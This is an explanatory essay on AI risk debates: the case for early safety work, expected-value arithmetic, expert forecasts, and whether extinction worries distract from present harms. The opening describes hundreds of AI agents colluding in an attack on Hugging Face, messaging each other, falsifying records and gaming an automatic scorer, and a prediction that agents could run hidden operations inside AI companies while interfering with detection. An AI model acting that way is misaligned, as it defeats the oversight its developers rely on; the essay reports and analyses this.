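Cotra admits that her initial assumptions about the attack were wrong. She expected to find a few agents, acting separately or under a common plan, but there were hundreds, and they had found one another. She doubted that they were exchanging messages and assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. She also didn't expect them to be so willing to help one another or to try to falsify records. She had spent years studying how AI might take over, so her surprise suggests that even people who expect trouble from AI can't predict what form it will take.

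At the end of August 2026 she also predicted that by the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. Such agents would keep running without permission and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. If nobody has found such an operation by the deadline, she could still be right, because she predicted only that agents would be able to do this, not that they would, and because a successful operation would be hard to find.

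## Why the work is done in advance

In 2015 no AI agent had broken into a company, and by most estimates the machines rationalists worried about were decades away. Rationalists still thought people should start working on the problem immediately. Alexander gave the argument in five steps in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will eventually build human-level AI.
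2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so much stronger than humanity that people's survival will depend on its goals.
4. Research done now can improve the chances of getting those goals right.
5. People should probably do that research now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and about 50% confident in each of the last two. When he had presented the steps in an earlier discussion, most readers accepted the first three and doubted only that starting so soon was useful.

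The first three steps contain no date and no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could accept all three and still expect alignment to be easy. How much early work is worth doing also depends on that likelihood, how bad and how permanent a catastrophe would be, how long a solution would take, and how many people are already looking for one.

### The expected-value sum

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is

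0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million.

A project that removes one ten-thousandth of this risk lowers it from 10% to 9.999% and averts 80,000 expected deaths. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the same project averts 800. The table also shows the results for a less effective project.

| Chance of catastrophe | Removes 1 part in 10,000 of the risk | Removes 1 part in a million | Removes 1 part in a billion |
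|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 800 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 8 | 0.008 |

How much a project can reduce the risk matters as much as the size of the risk. Suppose an AI project costs $100 million. GiveWell estimates that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, so they could save about 20,000 people with that money. If the risk is 10%, the AI project would save as many people in expectation by removing 1/40,000 of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the project would have to remove 1/400. Researchers have surveyed experts many times about the size of the risk, but nobody knows how to measure what fraction of it a given project removes. A project could even increase the risk if it draws people into building the AI that poses it.

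Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for making AI risk a priority, worried about doing harm too, mainly through exaggerated press coverage that might lead to premature regulation. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and was much surer that it was at least 1%. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But he could think of no other development as likely to change the world so much in that time, with such a gap between its best and worst outcomes. He thought these stakes more than made up for the 90% chance that nothing of the kind would happen by 2036.

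### What longtermism adds

The sum counts only people alive today, so someone who gives no weight to future generations can accept it. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than a disaster certain to kill 800 million people. Many people think the first is much worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between the first war and peace. The deaths of the last 1% would also prevent every later generation from existing.

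Longtermists count those generations among the lives at stake. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth if it stays habitable for a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. At that scale, almost any reduction would justify almost any sacrifice, and critics find this part of the argument the hardest to take seriously.

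Thorstad has shown that the result depends on an assumption about later risks. If humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction in this century and in every century after it, it can expect to survive nine centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely raises the average to ten. If the risk is 1% per century, the average rises from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. To get Bostrom's huge numbers, longtermists have to assume that the danger is unusually high now and will later fall almost to zero. Some of them do expect this, because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, but they have to defend that prediction too.

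Longtermists may also care more about how good the future is than about how many people live in it. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that AI smarter than humans would plausibly also be better at preserving itself and its goals. People who influence its initial goals could therefore affect the world for a very long time. Most political achievements are much less secure, because the next government can undo them.

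Concern for people alive today is enough to justify some early work if the probability of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near 10% and the work has a reasonable chance of helping. Longtermism matters more when the probability is very small, or when someone has to choose between reducing AI risk and preventing a disaster that would kill many people but leave survivors.

### How long a solution might take

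Alexander's critics in 2015 asked what Alan Turing could have done in 1945 to prevent computer hacking. They said he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them. They thought work on AI risk would look equally silly in hindsight.

Alexander replied that he wanted researchers to understand problems that would affect minds of many designs, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for the AI of 2075. If the fate of the Earth depended on having faster-than-light ships by 2120, he wrote, people would be glad to have discovered relativity long before they could build anything that used it.

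He gave three examples of such problems. An AI that learns from rewards might take control of the reward. For example, a program meant to cure cancer could change its own count of cures. An AI that multiplies probabilities by payoffs could fall for a version of Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Anyone could then control it by threatening a large enough punishment. And an AI might follow an order too literally, like the film robot Ultron, which is told to bring peace and decides to destroy all life.

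After eleven years, Alexander's first example has held up best. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and companies struggle with the same fault in ordinary programming tasks. The second has hardly mattered so far, because language models don't choose their words by adding up probabilities and payoffs. The third looks less serious than it did, since these models are good at working out what people mean, though he had allowed for that possibility. The three examples have held up better than the locked box, but someone who had divided their time equally between them would have spent much of it on work that current systems did not need.

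Karnofsky once gave a lot of weight to the objection that AI would change too much for early work to be useful. He changed his mind partly because researchers showed him problems they could already study, and partly because he came to think that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years. If it did, its methods would probably resemble existing ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives soon and a 90% chance that it arrives later, and that present work has a 50% chance of being relevant in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. Present work then has a 9.5% chance of being relevant overall, and more than half of that comes from the early arrival. Someone preparing for AI should therefore pay special attention to the early dates, even if they expect a late one.

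A different worry is that early work will be unnecessary. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its first investigation, in August 2015, that other people might do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand. But building a field of research can take many years. A student who starts a doctorate when the danger becomes obvious may finish too late. Karnofsky thought training people and supporting new institutions would be useful even if their first projects failed.

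Alexander also doubted that later researchers would have everything they needed. Animals' brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without protection against heroin, because until recently no animal could make it. A reward system that worked well in rats became dangerous in people. Researchers who had tested only weaker AI systems might likewise learn the wrong lesson. Some problems also take a very long time however many people work on them. Philosophers had been discussing Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general answer. The median date for human-level AI in a survey by Bostrom and Müller was 2040, which was only 25 years away when Alexander was writing and is 14 years away now.

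### How few people were working on it

Early work is worth more when few other people are doing it, because the first researchers in a field can choose the easiest and most important problems. A common rough assumption is that the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it. On that assumption, an extra person adds twenty times as much when there are 100 researchers as when there are 2,000.

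In 2015 very few people worked on AI risk. MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford each had about a million dollars a year. Alexander complained that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as people had spent on AI risk in all of history. He had heard that money was no longer the main shortage after Musk's gift of $10 million, and he thought the field mostly needed clever people. However, Open Philanthropy reported that about 300 groups had applied for Musk's money, requesting nearly $100 million in total. Many of those proposals may have been poor, but plenty of people evidently wanted to do the work.

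The field is much larger today. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI and thinks the true figure is a few thousand. Qureshi compares this with a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. The field is still small, but the argument from neglect has weakened since 2015 and will keep weakening if the field grows.

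### Overpopulation on Mars

A problem isn't worth working on just because it is neglected. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the example of overpopulation on Mars, which nobody works on, when an interviewer asked him about dangerous AI in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he imagines people dying on a crowded, polluted Mars hundreds of years from now. If someone asked how he could not care about them, he would answer that it is "just not productive to work on that right now."

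Ng thought human-level AI was equally remote. He saw no path from the software he was building to anything that might turn evil, and he thought progress would need very different algorithms. English-to-Chinese translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He said an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything useful about it. He was more worried that machines would put people out of work.

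In March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, Ng repeated the comparison, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He added that he did not object to people setting up committees to study killer robots, but he didn't want to be on one.

Stuart Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. AI companies are trying to build human-level AI, but nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. In another of the book's analogies, which Time retells, an advanced alien civilisation e-mails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

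Both analogies assume a good deal. The aliens have announced when they will arrive, but in 2015 there was no agreed date for human-level AI. Ng's comparison is misleading whatever the date, because Mars would fill up slowly, and people living there could see it happening and respond as it got worse. People will not be able to respond to AI that way if rationalists are right that it could pass through the human range quickly and that a first failure could be final.

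Ng was right in 2015 that AI needed new ideas. The most important one, the design behind today's language models, came from Google in 2017. Models built on it could soon translate between English and Chinese well enough for most everyday purposes. His objection that he couldn't see how to do useful work was stronger, since even Alexander put the chance that such work was possible at only about 50%.

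### The charge of reasoning from tiny probabilities

Other critics say the expected-value argument is a form of Pascal's Wager. If a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every ordinary good, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster can demand our money. Rationalists know this problem well. Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who threatens to harm an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars.

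They usually reply that the probabilities they assign aren't tiny. A 10% chance of death is much higher than the risks for which people buy insurance or wear seat belts. Qureshi thinks a 10% chance of rapid and dramatic change would justify preparing for it. She also recommends using common sense and other rules of thumb alongside expected value.

This is only a partial answer to the charge. The chance of a catastrophe may be 10%, but in the example the chance that a particular project prevents it is one in 100,000. Many actions with similarly low odds of making a difference, such as voting and inspecting a building for fire risks, are still sensible because many people do them and the effects add up. Ten thousand projects that each removed one ten-thousandth of the original risk would remove all of it. Bets in Pascal's wager don't add up like this, because God is no more likely to exist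 if more people bet on him.

The charge is much stronger against the longtermist calculation, in which reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Nobody can estimate a project's effect that precisely, or even be sure that the project reduces the risk at all. A small error in the estimate would matter more than everything people know about the project.

### When experts expect human-level AI

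The strength of the case depends partly on when human-level AI might arrive, and researchers have asked experts about this for more than a decade. Alexander's figure of 2040 came from Bostrom and Müller's survey of about 170 people in 2012 and 2013, some of them at conferences on general AI, where optimists were likely to gather. Respondents who were among the most cited AI scientists gave a median of 2050. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that these scientists strongly expected human-level AI this century but thought it very hard to say when.

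In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of an AI society when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat, but an expert who expected superintelligence in thirty years would have had to choose "more than 25 years", and might still have been very worried. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's reasons for concern. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that they also found his results similar to those of Bostrom and Müller, and that Etzioni apologised.

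In late 2023, AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its median date for human-level AI was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published newer figures from a panel of experts and from superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, collects them continuously.

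| Survey | What people had to date | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
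| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system passes several tests, including a long conversation with judges and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put the two almost seventy years apart, so they can't have had a settled view of the date. The later surveys disagree partly because their definitions differ, and the institute's is especially demanding. In another report from 2026, the institute noted that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

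The AI Futures Project extrapolates from measurements instead of averaging opinions. In April 2026 its forecasters estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, or growing six- to eightfold each year. If that continued, AI systems would soon be doing projects that take people months. But the trend could stop, and projects that long may require skills that shorter tasks don't test.

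Experts also disagree about the danger. Qureshi reports that the median respondent to AI Impacts gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, and that between a third and a half gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Even at 0.38%, a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk averts about 3,000 expected deaths. The respondents can't check these forecasts against past cases, so their agreement that the risk is above zero is more informative than any of the figures.

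### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for these differences. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. He defined AGI as AI that is better at research than the best human scientists.

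Of those who answered, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as someone using a weaker system to make a weapon. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI.

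Field found that experts' answers fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. The other expected AI to become an agent that would want to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

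Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but his own results give some reason to doubt this. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were only slightly more likely to reject the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was about 0.23, which accounts for only 5% of the variation in answers. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Field gave his respondents short texts on AI, including one by Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages may be too little to persuade anyone, but Russell's explanation should have made more difference if ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement.

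The sample is another problem. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. But that bias would tend to make the group look more worried than AI researchers in general, so the true share who thought AGI too distant to worry about could be higher than 42%.

### Short timelines and the "long term"

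"Long-term" is a poor description of concern about human-level AI under current forecasts, though people often use it. It made sense in 2016, when Karnofsky thought that transformative AI might well be more than a hundred years away. If the Metaculus median is right, a general AI system will arrive within about six years. Even if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, someone who is now thirty would be in their fifties. On either forecast, a catastrophe would happen to people who are alive today, and its effects would be permanent.

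Short timelines answer Ng's objection and make it more likely that research on present systems will apply to dangerous ones. But they also remove some of the reasons for starting early, because there is less time to train students and a problem that needs 25 years of thought will not get them. Karnofsky wanted philanthropists to give slow, steady support to a young field, which is a poor plan if the field has only six years. Anyone who believes that alignment will take decades and that human-level AI is close needs a way to gain time, which is why MIRI now campaigns for a halt.

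## The dispute over present harms

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men and as many as 35% of darker-skinned women. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those chosen from about 18% to 47%.

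AI ethics researchers often start from cases like these. They disagree with the rationalists partly about whether anyone will build a superintelligence. They also say that fear of a disaster that may never happen draws attention, money and lawmaking away from people whom AI already harms.

### The case for putting present harms first

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in a 2023 Scientific American article, *Focus on AI’s real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*, that the real threat from AI is the harm it already causes, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They list discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care; hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English; and management software that cheats workers of their wages.

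Working on documented harms has practical advantages. Lawyers can find the victims of a biased program and the firm that sold it, and anyone with the records can check whether a repair worked. Nobody can check in the same way whether a project meant to prevent extinction has worked. Someone with a year to spend could reasonably choose to work on hospital software even if she thought extinction was a serious possibility.

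Another argument concerns justice. The people harmed by faulty systems tend to have little power already, and few of them agreed to the use of those systems. If society ranks problems by how many people might die, a large enough hypothetical disaster can delay action on these harms indefinitely. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this "deferred justice". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 paper, adds a complaint from poorer countries. The paper does not dismiss existential risk, but it asks who decided that this was the most important risk, and points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before language models.

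Other critics care most about who takes the blame. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues replied that the harms of AI follow from what people and companies do with it, and that the law should make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products. If the public comes to see AI as a creature with its own aims, the company that built it may avoid responsibility more easily. Khlaaf made a similar complaint about OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

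Hanna and Bender also distrust much of the evidence about how capable AI is. In Scientific American they complain that too many publications come from company laboratories or from academics with industry funding, and that other researchers can't reproduce the results. One of their examples is a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. But it applies less to findings from people with nothing to sell, and academics have repeated some of the misalignment experiments on models that anyone can download.

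The claim that existential risk is a distraction is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing current issues. The complaint became much more common in 2023, after the Statement on AI Risk. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems that regulation needs to solve. Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

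### Acemoglu and Alexander

The economist Daron Acemoglu had made the same demand in the Washington Post in 2021. He told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He described lost jobs, damage to democratic debate and the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, and concluded that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence.

Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the article in effect argued that AI can't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. He compared this to arguing that warnings of famine by 2100 must be wrong because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, or that the stock market can't crash because share prices fell by half a percent yesterday.

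Alexander is right that a present danger is no evidence against a future one, but he went too far in saying that the article contained no other argument. Acemoglu also wrote, briefly, that nearly all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and that AI could do nothing close to true reasoning. That was a reason to think superintelligence was far away, though it looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2021.

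Alexander also questioned how much present harm Acemoglu had shown. Acemoglu wrote mostly about employment and cited his own research, which he summarised as finding that firms that increase their use of AI by 1% reduce their hiring by about 1%. But the research paper found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander's criticism of the evidence available in 2021 was fair, but it doesn't apply to the surveillance of Uyghurs, which he agreed was real and extremely bad, or to cases like the hospital program.

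In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander quotes a reader named Eugene Norman, who objected to the comparison with climate change. Norman argued that future climate change is a later stage of present climate change, whereas narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. He thought it never would, because algorithms do not become self-aware.

Alexander didn't think self-awareness mattered, since computers without it could already beat people at chess and write decent essays. He answered the rest of the objection by distinguishing a program that has learned a task from the method it used to learn. A formula that uses a prisoner's age and crime to recommend parole can't play chess at all and will never become superintelligent. But the learning method behind DeepMind's Go program also mastered chess within a day, and then shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.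 Alexander expected such methods to become steadily more general, moving from board games to video games, writing, whole careers and finally the pursuit of long-term goals in the world. In 2021 he thought the field had reached writing and art, but that progress might get stuck on motivation and attention.

His comparison with climate change fits only some AI systems. It works well for the systems that companies now sell as agents, which grew out of the language models of 2021. But many of the best-documented harms come from simple scoring programs like the parole formula, which are not early versions of anything more powerful. Norman's objection also points to a difference in the remedies. Cutting emissions to make famine in 2100 less likely also limits wildfires in the decades before then, but a court that throws out a biased parole formula does not directly reduce the risk from superintelligence.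 Alexander's basic point still holds, because he needed only one example in which present harm doesn't rule out future harm.

Another of his readers, Deiseach, compared the argument about superintelligence to a warning about a fifty-foot dog with three heads. She promised to worry about it "*after* you get this normal dog's teeth out of my backside". Dealing with present harms first makes sense if superintelligence can be dealt with later, but rationalists deny that it can, because a solution might take decades and there might be no second chance.

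A third reader, Dionysus, imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who notices that gunpowder weapons keep improving, warns that they will one day destroy whole cities, and proposes a Gunpowder Safety Committee. He is right about the danger, but his committee can do nothing useful about nuclear weapons centuries before anyone discovers uranium. A more sensible colleague tells him to worry about Ottoman cannons, which could soon bring down the city's walls. Alexander replied that the story can support either side. The people who look ahead are right if present harms are like noisy fireworks and superintelligence is like the cannons, but wrong if present harms are the cannons and superintelligence is the nuclear bomb. The two sides disagree about which description fits AI, and the comparison can't settle that.

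### Complements and substitutes

Some readers defended Acemoglu by arguing that the public has limited interest in AI, so attention to superintelligence takes attention away from unemployment and autonomous weapons. Alexander answered them the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, using the economic distinction between complements and substitutes. Having more of one good makes people want more of its complements, as with printers and ink, and less of its substitutes, as with tea and coffee.

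Alexander thought most pairs of worries were either complements or unrelated, and joked that present and future AI risk must be the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe". People who hear about police brutality probably become more willing to believe that the police also fake evidence, so campaigners against one have no reason to complain about campaigners against the other. Nobody says we should stop worrying about nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia, or stop preparing for pandemics because people are dying of pneumonia. These last two pairs closely resemble the AI case, since each sets a large, uncertain disaster against a smaller, obvious one.

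Outside the debate over AI, people rarely argue that resources for one problem should go to another. One exception is the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who has argued for more than twenty years that much of the money meant for preventing climate change would do more good against malaria and malnutrition. Alexander suggested that people who write opinion articles make this argument about AI because they consider work on superintelligence silly, so they think its supporters could give it up without losing anything of value.

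He added that the money would not go where Acemoglu wanted it. Long-term AI research depended on donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk, who were unlikely to pay for research on unemployment instead. If the fund lost interest in AI, it would probably spend its money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, because its purpose was to prevent catastrophes. Musk would find something else that interested him.

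This answer works well for donors with a fixed purpose, who provided most of the money for AI risk in 2021. It works less well for governments and AI companies, which now pay for both kinds of work. A company's staff can run only a limited number of tests before a model is released, and a legislature may pass only one major AI law in a decade.

Concern about catastrophe can enlarge a shared budget, so it does not have to reduce work on present harms. Suppose an agency has 100 people working on discrimination by AI. If the agency moves 30 of them to other work because it fears catastrophe, efforts against discrimination suffer. But if the legislature responds to the same fear by funding 60 more staff, 40 for catastrophe and 20 for discrimination, the share of staff working on discrimination falls from 100% to 75% while their number rises from 100 to 120. Critics who cite the falling share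 and rationalists who cite the rising number could both be describing this agency accurately.

### Three experiments on attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

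Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
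| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not asked | not asked |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | not asked in this form | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some will appear to succeed by luck. After correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 was borderline, and it did not recur in the larger experiment in June. In every group in that experiment, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

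A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further than the evidence when it took the results to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. Each participant also read about only one kind of risk, so nobody had to choose between two stories, as an editor does when the front page has room for only one.

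The distraction claim is also partly about people who were not in the experiments, such as a senator's staff or the board of a foundation, who might respond to the news differently from members of the public who take online surveys. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which frightening stories push ordinary worries out of people's minds. But the experiments measured attitudes, so other evidence is needed to show whether such stories affect budgets or laws.

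### Money and law

Fear of extinction reached the front pages in the spring of 2023, so the rest of that year gives a rough indication of what happened to other concerns. Google searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed about as frequent as before or became more frequent. After allowing for general interest in AI, searches about copyright tended to fall a little when interest in extinction rose, while searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, tended to rise. Most other topics showed no clear effect.

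The main donors to AI ethics also kept giving. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also received more per year than before. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These sums suggest that funding for AI ethics was not falling, though foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and some of these decisions may have been under way before the spring. The league's 2023 grant from Ford comes to about $440,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020 alone, which helps explain the resentment. The gap may be unfair even if no money was diverted, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given the money to the league.

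The legal record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a loss for all its supporters, whichever harms concerned them most.

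The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions about risks were on subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government explained that other international bodies and national laws were already dealing with bias and misinformation. This is partly reasonable, because a summit is a natural place to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone. But saying that others are dealing with a problem does not show that they will solve it. Early in 2024 a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

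None of these figures can show what would have happened without the fear of extinction. AI ethics might have received even more attention in 2023 if it had been the only source of alarm about ChatGPT, or much less if nobody had been alarmed at all. People who argue about distraction are often arguing about the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, a minister shouldn't spend even an hour on it, but if the chance is 10%, spending all his time on biased software would distract him from a serious danger.

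### How far the two fields work together

If the two concerns were natural complements, one might expect the people who study them to work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who wrote *Mind the Gap!*, looked for signs of this in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keyword, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and found almost equal numbers in the two fields. Only 9.5% contained keywords from both. They then traced co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

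Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others if the calculation leaves out everyone who has worked on both subjects. Of every 157 collaborations that remain, about 74 would be between two safety authors, 57 between two ethics authors and 26 between one of each. The separation is real, because only about half of the pairs would have matched if these authors had chosen partners without regard to field.

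However, 51% of the 4,564 authors had worked on both subjects. A calculation that leaves them out will make the two fields look further apart than they are. The keyword method makes the fields look too close, because it counts a safety researcher who once used a word from the ethics list as working on both. The true separation is probably somewhere in between.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, rather than from a quarrel between safety and ethics. Their study left out papers that had not been peer reviewed, so it missed a good deal of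 safety research, which often appears first on websites and forums.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also rarely engage with each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from up to July 2025, divided almost equally between the two fields. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Only 32 attacked the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Another 59 did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope for, working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements. Three quarters of ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics.

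Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal to talk, but their scores measure only whether a paper raises the subject. A paper on how to speed up one step of a safety test may have no reason to discuss discrimination. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own judgements, so the final check was not fully independent.

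The study is more useful on where the two fields meet. Researchers in both want to know what goes on inside AI models, whether tests measure what they are meant to, and how a system could learn what people value. The last question attracts both cooperation and conflict. Papers that combine the fields might use a safety technique for training models on human preferences to examine whose preferences a model should follow. The hostile papers often question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

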